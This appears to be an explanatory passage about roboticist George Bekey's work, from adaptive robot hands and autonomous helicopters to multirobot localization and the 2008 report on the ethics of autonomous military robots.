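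After contact, pressure on the sensors triggered closing, and the motors stopped once the grip was firm enough. The joints of each finger were mechanically linked so that they curled together. Each of the two pairs of fingers had one motor, which drove both fingers through a pivoting bar. If one finger met the object first, the bar tilted and the other kept closing. The thumb had two motors, so the hand needed only four in total.

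The hand's fingers stopped when they met resistance, so they could wrap around an irregular object without anyone measuring it precisely. This is probably what USC Viterbi Magazine means by a hand that adapts to arbitrary shapes "without any external control". It also explains the handshake for which USC remembers the hand, since the fingers could close around a person's hand without crushing it.

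The Belgrade/USC hand's design limited its dexterity, because it could not move one joint without moving others. The Utah/MIT hand of the 1980s had four fingers with sixteen separately controlled joints, so it could in principle roll or turn an object between its fingertips. The Belgrade/USC hand was better suited to holding a hammer than to threading a needle, so engineers who wanted fine manipulation had good reason to choose a rival design.

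Ballon and Yortsos's tribute and USC Viterbi Magazine both date the hand to 1977 and call it the first of its kind, which the tribute describes as a humanoid five-fingered robotic hand. Neither claim fits the record well. Tomović and G. Boni had published a paper on an adaptive artificial hand in 1962, and the five-fingered Belgrade hand that came out of this work already used touch to control its grip. According to the renewal summary, the previous grant had produced a robotic hand and the collaboration was three years old, which puts the Belgrade/USC hand in the mid-to-late 1980s. USC may have meant an intermediate model, but it would still have come after the Belgrade hand.

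Bekey's group mainly added the preshaping, which had an obvious medical use. Someone with an artificial hand can supply only a few control signals, perhaps from forearm muscles, and cannot direct each finger separately. From 1990 to 1994, Bekey and Thea Iberall had a grant to study how people grasp and to find the smallest set of signals a user would need to supply, with the prosthesis controlling the rest of the grasp automatically.

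### Learning to walk and fly

The Phony Pony's designers wrote the rules for its gait by hand, but in the early 1990s students in Bekey's laboratory tried to generate a gait automatically. Robohub mentions a walking machine controlled by genetic algorithms, which are search methods modeled on natural selection. Such an algorithm starts with many random controllers, scores each one, keeps the better ones, and combines and slightly alters them to make the next generation.

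Anthony Lewis, Andrew Fagg and Alan Solidum used this method in 1992 on a six-legged robot with a small neural network as its controller. A random network almost never walks, so at first all the candidates score about equally badly, which leaves no basis for choosing among them. They therefore searched in two stages, first for connections that made a single leg swing back and forth, and then for connections between legs that produced a walk. People still had to decide which intermediate steps to reward.

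Lewis and Fagg also worked with Bekey and James Montgomery on a model helicopter that could fly itself. A helicopter is a harder test than a walking machine because it cannot stand still while a computer finishes its calculations. Their controller ran separate "behaviors" at once. The lower ones kept the aircraft level and at the right height, and the higher ones handled navigation. The group entered the helicopter in an international aerial robotics competition in 1994.

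Montgomery and Bekey later tried teaching by demonstration. In work published in 1998, they recorded a teacher flying the helicopter and built the controller from the recordings, so nobody had to write equations for the aircraft. Bekey had spent the 1960s on nearly the same problem, predicting a pilot's hand movements from what the pilot saw, but now the model would fly the aircraft.

According to a caption in Paul's USC article, under a photograph from about 1998, some of the helicopter project's technology "went directly into" the helicopter that flew on Mars. The caption does not specify which technology.

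NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) led the development of that helicopter, Ingenuity, which first flew on Mars in April 2021. Its two rotors turned in opposite directions and spun unusually fast because the air on Mars is only about 1 percent as dense as on Earth. It tracked its movement by following features in pictures from a downward-facing camera and combining them with readings from motion sensors and a laser altimeter. None of this design came directly from a behavior-based model helicopter of the 1990s.

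A looser connection through Bekey's former students is plausible. Montgomery moved to JPL, and in 2002 he, Stergios Roumeliotis and Andrew Johnson published a method for combining motion sensors with camera images to guide a spacecraft's landing. Ingenuity's navigation uses the same broad type of method. Two of Bekey's former students therefore worked on a related problem nearly twenty years earlier, but this does not support the claim that technology went "directly" to Mars.

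### Robots that share position estimates

Bekey's interest in robot teams goes back at least to 1987, when he received a grant to use a neural network to assign jobs to several mobile robots. Each unit in the network represented a possible pairing of a robot with a work location, and the most active units determined which robot went to each location. He planned to test the method only in simulation. By 1999 he was working with Deborah Estrin, Matarić, Sukhatme and others on real robots that formed a wireless network as they moved. They expected methods in which each robot interacted mainly with its neighbors to work better as the team grew.

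A robot in a team has to track its position. It can count wheel turns, but wheels slip, and the errors add up. *Distributed Multirobot Localization*, a 2002 paper by Roumeliotis and Bekey, described a way for robots to correct each other's position estimates whenever they met.

Imagine two robots in a corridor. Robot A estimates that it is at 10 meters, with a typical error of 1 meter. Robot B estimates 14 meters, with a typical error of 2. The expected gap is 4 meters, but when they meet, A measures it as 6. At least one estimate is wrong, and B's is the more doubtful, so B should move further. If *P* is the square of each robot's typical error and *d* is the measured gap minus the expected one, the corrections are

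A moves by −*d* × *P*_A / (*P*_A + *P*_B)

B moves by +*d* × *P*_B / (*P*_A + *P*_B)

Here *P*_A is 1, *P*_B is 4 and *d* is 2. A's estimated position moves back 0.4 meters to 9.6, and B's moves forward 1.6 meters to 15.6, so the gap is now 6 meters. Both typical errors have fallen to about 0.9 meters, a small improvement even for A, which started with the better estimate. This example assumes a perfect measurement. A real measurement has some error, which makes the corrections smaller.

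Afterwards, the two estimates are no longer independent. If the robots measured the same gap again and treated the result as fresh evidence, each would cut its estimated error to about 0.6 meters without gaining any new information. If they did this repeatedly, their estimated errors would become very small, while their real errors could still be large. So the method also records how the errors of each pair of robots vary together, a quantity called the cross-covariance.

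That record is useful as well as necessary. Suppose A sees a landmark and learns that it is at 9.1 meters, half a meter behind its estimate. If neither robot has moved since they met, B must also be half a meter behind its own estimate, although B never saw the landmark.

The standard tool for estimating the robots' positions is a Kalman filter, which combines predictions and measurements according to how uncertain each one is. Ordinarily, one computer would have to receive every robot's data continuously. Roumeliotis and Bekey noticed that, between meetings, a robot's movement changes the cross-covariance (a measure of how errors in two robots' estimates are related) only through a multiplying factor that the robot can calculate by itself. Each robot can therefore store its own factor and travel without communicating. When two robots meet, they multiply their stored factors together and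 get the same result as a central computer would have.

They applied the method to a group of three robots and found that sharing information improved the robots' position estimates. Three is a small team, and the method becomes more demanding as the team grows. It reduces how often robots have to communicate, but a meeting between two robots can change the estimates of all the others, so every robot has to receive the update. A robot that misses a message keeps an outdated record.

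In April 2000, Bekey and his brother Ivan held a workshop in Washington on building solar power stations in space, a job that might take hundreds of free-flying robots. The agenda also included factories on the moon and machines that could copy themselves.

### Biology and autonomy in the 2005 book

*Autonomous Robots*, subtitled *From Biological Inspiration to Implementation and Control*, treats biology as a source of robot designs. Bekey begins his case for this by defining autonomy as operating in the real world "without any form of external control for extended periods of time". Animals already do this. They find their way, keep their balance and recover from disturbances in surroundings that nobody has arranged for them, so engineers can study them as working examples.

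Bekey did not think robots had to look like animals. He called the Phony Pony's structure "highly non-biological", and its four legs matched, unlike a horse's. Its pattern of steps came from biology, as did the robot hand's way of opening to the right shape before touching an object. The helicopter had no animal anatomy and was controlled by layers of simple reactions.

The Phony Pony hardly meets his demanding definition. Nobody steered it, but it needed a cable to the building next door and could not sense the ground in front of it. The definition also covers only independence from outside control, so a machine could meet it and still do something foolish or harmful.

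## Robot ethics and autonomous military robots

### From defense contracts to ethics

At a Los Angeles aerospace company, Bekey developed a hybrid computer to simulate the flight of an intercontinental missile. In the 1990s, his USC laboratory took several large contracts and grants from the Defense Department. In *Robots and Ethics*, an interview on the Austrian defense ministry's website, Bekey (2010) said he was pleased to have money for his doctoral students but became "increasingly uncomfortable" with military robots. He added that he was a patriot, believed countries needed armed forces, and did not mean to criticize the American military directly. His concern led him to join a committee on robot ethics in the IEEE's robotics society.

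In retirement, Bekey taught part-time at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly). The book site 49th Shelf gives his title there as Distinguished Professor of Engineering. According to USC, he also worked with two start-up companies and sat on a local committee that helped schoolteachers use robots in class.

Then he saw a news item about Patrick Lin, a philosopher new to Cal Poly who was interested in the ethics of nanotechnology and robotics. Bekey contacted him, and they wrote a proposal on robot ethics, which the US Office of Naval Research funded over many competitors. Keith Abney, a philosophy lecturer, became the third author. His account, in Mustang News' *Cal Poly professors lay the groundwork for emerging technology and sciences*, begins with Lin's research group, which first studied nanotechnology and took up military robots as interest in them grew during the Iraq War.

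That group, the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, says it was founded in 2007. Its press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), lists Bekey as a faculty researcher, and the report's title page lists him with the group as of December 2008. The group gives no start or end date for his membership, and its current team list includes Lin and Abney but not Bekey.

### The case for armed robots

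Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote *Autonomous Military Robotics* for a navy that was already developing robots for air, sea and land. They said they wanted to guide this research without delaying it. A Pentagon plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics", and they feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food.

"Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design" largely kept Bekey's earlier definitions of a robot and of autonomy, but required an autonomous machine to be independent only "in some areas of operation". A landmine is not a robot under these definitions because its pressure switch reacts without thinking. The Navy's Phalanx gun is a robot because it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without a human decision. In 2010 Bekey applied the same idea to the Predator drone, which he considered a robot when it took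 off, navigated and landed, but not when a person decided to fire its missile.

The first argument for military robots was that they save soldiers' lives. Roadside bombs and similar devices had caused more than 40 percent of American casualties in Iraq since 2003. By 2007 the military had reportedly sent over 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and they had neutralized 10,000 of the bombs. This is good evidence for using robots to dispose of bombs, but not for allowing them to shoot people.

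The second argument was that robots might behave more ethically than soldiers. In a 2006 survey by the Army Surgeon General's office, about 10 percent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating a noncombatant unnecessarily, and fewer than half would have reported a comrade for unethical behavior. A robot would not act out of fear or revenge, and its cameras might discourage the people around it from committing crimes. Following the roboticist Ronald Arkin, Lin and colleagues therefore asked only that a robot break the laws of war less often than people do, which they considered "a low standard to satisfy".

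The survey measured human behavior, though, so it did not show how often a robot would shoot the wrong person. A robot's lack of emotion does not make it better at identifying targets. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in South Africa, killing nine soldiers on its own side and wounding 14.

### Programming the laws of war

The report's discussion of how to program ethics owes much to Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* came out the same year, so it is not reliable evidence of Bekey's own opinions.

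One method is to give the robot rules to follow. The best-known rules come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction: a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The first law would disqualify any robot soldier. A robot could also break it without knowing. For example, a criminal could have one robot place dynamite, a second attach the cord and a third light it, without any of them knowing that someone would get hurt. A robot could instead weigh the consequences of each possible action, but it might not finish calculating in time to act.

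The other method is to let the robot learn from feedback, as a child does. Learning works best with a single clear goal. In a situation unlike its training, the robot has only what it has learned to guide it, and a neural network provides no explanation for its choices.

Lin and colleagues preferred a hybrid approach that added learning to some fixed rules. They based it on virtue ethics, which asks what kind of character someone has instead of which rule applies. Virtues depend partly on the job. Good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman, and a robot soldier would need to be fierce to its enemies, helpful to its allies and reliable at telling them apart. Nobody could build such a machine in 2008, so in the meantime they proposed programming robots with the laws of war and with the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when troops on a given mission may use force.

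Two legal requirements matter most. Proportionality means using no more force than the military goal requires. Discrimination means never deliberately targeting civilians. An attack can still be lawful if the attacker foresees civilian deaths, as long as they are unintended and the military gain is large enough. The philosopher Michael Walzer adds that soldiers should accept some extra danger to themselves to make civilians safer. Arkin thought robots could accept such danger better than people, because a robot can hold its fire while someone is shooting at it. But a robot that will not defend itself is easier for an enemy to capture and reprogram, and it may have cost millions of dollars.

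The law is also vague in places where a program needs a number. A human officer can interpret an order to minimize civilian harm, but a robot may need an exact limit, such as whether it can kill one high-ranking enemy if five civilians will die too. The rules of engagement do not settle this, so someone would have to choose the number in advance, probably far from the battlefield and without knowing who the civilians would be.

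### Telling combatants from civilians

Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield raised the most practical objection. He doubted that a machine could tell fighters from civilians, especially when insurgents wear civilian clothes. A robot would also have to recognize soldiers who were wounded or had surrendered.

A robot that classifies most people correctly could still mark many civilians as targets. Suppose it classifies 95 percent of people correctly and scans a street with 10 fighters and 200 civilians. It would identify nine or ten of the fighters but also mistake about ten civilians for fighters, so roughly half of the people it marks as targets would be civilians.

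Lin and colleagues agreed that the task was hard but replied that soldiers also get it wrong. They imagined a girl chasing a ball toward a robot in a building known to harbor terrorists. A frightened soldier might shoot her, and they thought a robot might be less likely to because it would not panic. That is plausible if the robot can recognize a girl and a ball, but Sharkey doubted that it could. A software fault would also be present in every robot that ran the software, unlike one soldier's misjudgment.

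They also considered ways to avoid the problem. John Canning of the Naval Surface Warfare Center had suggested that robots should target only weapons, so that an enemy who dropped his gun would be safe. Sharkey replied that a robot might mistake a child's ice cream cone for a gun. Another option was to use armed robots only in "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably left. If the street in the example had two civilians instead of 200, the robot would mistake one for a fighter only about once in ten scans. However, people who are old, ill or trapped often stay behind in such areas.

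Nobody knows what mistakes a new robot will make until it has made them. Lin and colleagues proposed long testing in stages, at first with no people present. An army could deploy the robots once their mistakes were on average no worse than a typical soldier's. But they also wrote that tests cannot reproduce a battlefield or try every path through millions of lines of code. If so, an army could not be very sure that the robots had met this standard.

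### Who answers for a robot's crimes

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons would always be wrong, because nobody could fairly be blamed if one committed a war crime. He reasoned that the programmer would not have chosen the act, the officer would not have controlled it, and blaming the machine would be pointless.

Lin and colleagues argued that robots should have a "slave morality". Such a robot can choose how to reach the goal its commander sets, but it cannot choose the goal. It can learn better methods, but it cannot rewrite the part of its program that contains the laws of war. It is therefore a tool, and the officer who decides to use it is responsible for it. If the officer did not know that the robot had a manufacturing fault or had been deliberately misprogrammed, the manufacturer or programmer is to blame instead.

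This establishes whom a military court should charge, but Sparrow's complaint was about fairness, and other parts of the report support him. The three authors wrote that no individual can predict with certainty what a very large program will do. They also thought nobody could reliably predict what a learning robot would learn, because engineers who knew would simply program it in. An officer who issues a rifle can predict much better what it will do. They later admitted that always holding the commander responsible "may oversimplify matters" and asked for more legal work.

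Civil law is more flexible. Drawing on the work of Peter Asaro, a consultant to the project, they pointed out that a court can divide liability, for example 10 percent to one party and 90 percent to another. If a robot injures someone because of a poor recognition program and a bad camera, the makers of both could have to pay. Punishing the robot itself would achieve little. Courts can fine a corporation because corporations exist to make money, but a robot has no money to lose and does not fear prison.

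Slave morality is also hard to reconcile with another claimed advantage, that a well-programmed robot would refuse illegal orders. The two are compatible only if the robot's program ranks the laws of war above its commander. Lin and colleagues gave the example of an officer who orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents. The robot's sensors detect many children inside, and it refuses. The robot may have more information than the officer, but an army depends on people following orders, and Lin and colleagues did not decide whether the order or the refusal should prevail. Bekey, discussing nearly the same case on his own in 2010, said that with the computers of the time, the conflicting instructions would most likely lock up the robot's computer, and it would freeze in place.

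### Easier wars and the report's recommendations

Asaro, Sparrow and Sharkey all worried that robots would make wars easier to start, because leaders would risk fewer of their own soldiers. Lin and colleagues replied that the same reasoning would count against body armor and battlefield medicine. This reply works against anyone who objects to every reduction in risk, but it is weaker against someone who accepts armor, which still leaves soldiers in danger, while objecting to sending no soldiers at all. Lin and colleagues still saw "something sensible" in the idea that war should have terrible consequences.

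Several other risks involved trade-offs. A switch that shuts down a runaway robot also gives the enemy something to attack. A robot that records crimes may make soldiers trust one another less. Robot patrols would keep peacekeepers out of danger but might alienate the people the patrols were meant to protect. If the United States built these weapons, other countries would eventually copy them.

In spite of all this, they did not think the dangers imminent enough to justify a pause in research. They recommended:

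- rigorous testing and a gradual introduction
- enough openness about secret programs for outsiders to anticipate problems
- clearer law on who is responsible when a robot causes harm
- limits on early armed robots, such as keeping them in kill boxes, having them target only weapons or other machines, or giving them only nonlethal force

Sharkey had warned that armed forces might cite ethicists' work as an excuse to go ahead without fixing anything. Because the Navy paid for the report, it was open to that suspicion, which its authors discussed. They thought outsiders would easily notice if the military ignored expert advice, but conceded that by then it might be too late for the victims.

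Cal Poly's online repository has recorded 24,336 downloads of the report. When an interviewer called it the first systematic study of the subject, Bekey pointed out that Arkin, Sharkey and others had published earlier. Lin continued to work on the issue and, according to Mustang News, attended a United Nations meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in April 2015.

### *Robot Ethics*

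The three authors then turned to robot ethics outside the military. PhilPeople's *Department Members* lists their 2011 article "Robot ethics: Mapping the issues for a mechanized world", published in *Artificial Intelligence*, and *Robot Ethics: The Ethical and Social Implications of Robotics*, the collection they edited for MIT Press. PhilPeople dates the book to 2011, while Ballon and Yortsos date it to 2012.

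The editors, Lin, Bekey and Abney, each wrote one of the opening chapters. Bekey's was "Current Trends in Robotics: Technology and Ethics", and Abney's covered ethical theory. Two of the editors' critics also contributed chapters, Sharkey on military robots and Sparrow on whether machines could ever be people.

By then Bekey was at least as worried about robots in medicine as in war. In 2010 he, Lin and Abney had applied to the National Science Foundation to study robots in health care with Maja Matarić of USC. They planned to use robots from her laboratory that worked with rehabilitation patients.

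### Bekey's own views on robots and society

Before his textbook came out in 2005, USC advertised Bekey as an expert on questions such as "Will future robots be dangerous?" and "Will they always obey us?" He also discussed ethics in a 2012 podcast interview with Robohub. In October 2016 he discussed the ethics of recent advances in robotics and AI with Ali Abbas, who directed USC's center for decisions and ethics, in a 24-minute interview published by DECIDE (2016). His 2010 interview is the best source for what he thought when he was not writing with philosophers.

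Bekey was more pessimistic about danger than the joint report, which relied on testing before deployment. He predicted that robots would hurt people and that designers would then add protection as "after-the-fact patches". Factories had put fences around industrial robots only after one killed a worker in Japan. He compared this with the common American belief that a crossing gets a traffic signal only after a car has killed a child there. He complained that engineers tended to solve technical problems and ignore social ones, and he thought society would be badly prepared.

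His examples came from the home. A robot might see a parent physically punishing a child, take it for an assault and injure the parent. A robot that could never harm a human could not defend its owner against a violent intruder. Two robots might interpret the same command differently. He seems to have thought that robots would not always obey, mostly because human instructions conflict or leave things out. He also thought a robot could one day show "functional" anger, an outward imitation of the emotion, by raising its voice and refusing certain commands.

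Bekey agreed with Wallach and Allen that machines could have a functional morality, the ability to assess and respond to moral problems. He thought people would come to expect this of robots and might even start judging one another by the robots' standard. His study of world religions influenced his thinking about robot ethics. Religions have always been concerned with whether people help or exploit others, and future robots might do either, but he doubted that a robot would care about its spiritual development. He took from Taoism the idea that good and bad are inseparable, so he was not surprised when a useful invention caused harm.

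In 2010, Bekey thought robots were at the stage personal computers had reached in the 1980s and would be everywhere within 10 to 20 years. He thought they would inevitably replace manual workers, who would need retraining for more skilled jobs. He still liked an oil company's robot from about ten years earlier that read a bar code on a car's windshield, found the fuel cap and filled the tank. The company had abandoned it after some months of testing.

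Bekey also approached robot rights differently from the joint report. Lin and colleagues asked what a robot would need to deserve rights, such as free will or consciousness, and thought that banning robots that choose their own goals was the only sure way to avoid the issue. Bekey paid more attention to people's attachment to robots. He had heard that American soldiers in Iraq grew so attached to their PackBots, small bomb-disposal robots, that they insisted on a ceremony when one was destroyed. He thought people would grant robots some rights out of such affection, and that custom and law would follow, long before any robot was conscious enough to ask for them.
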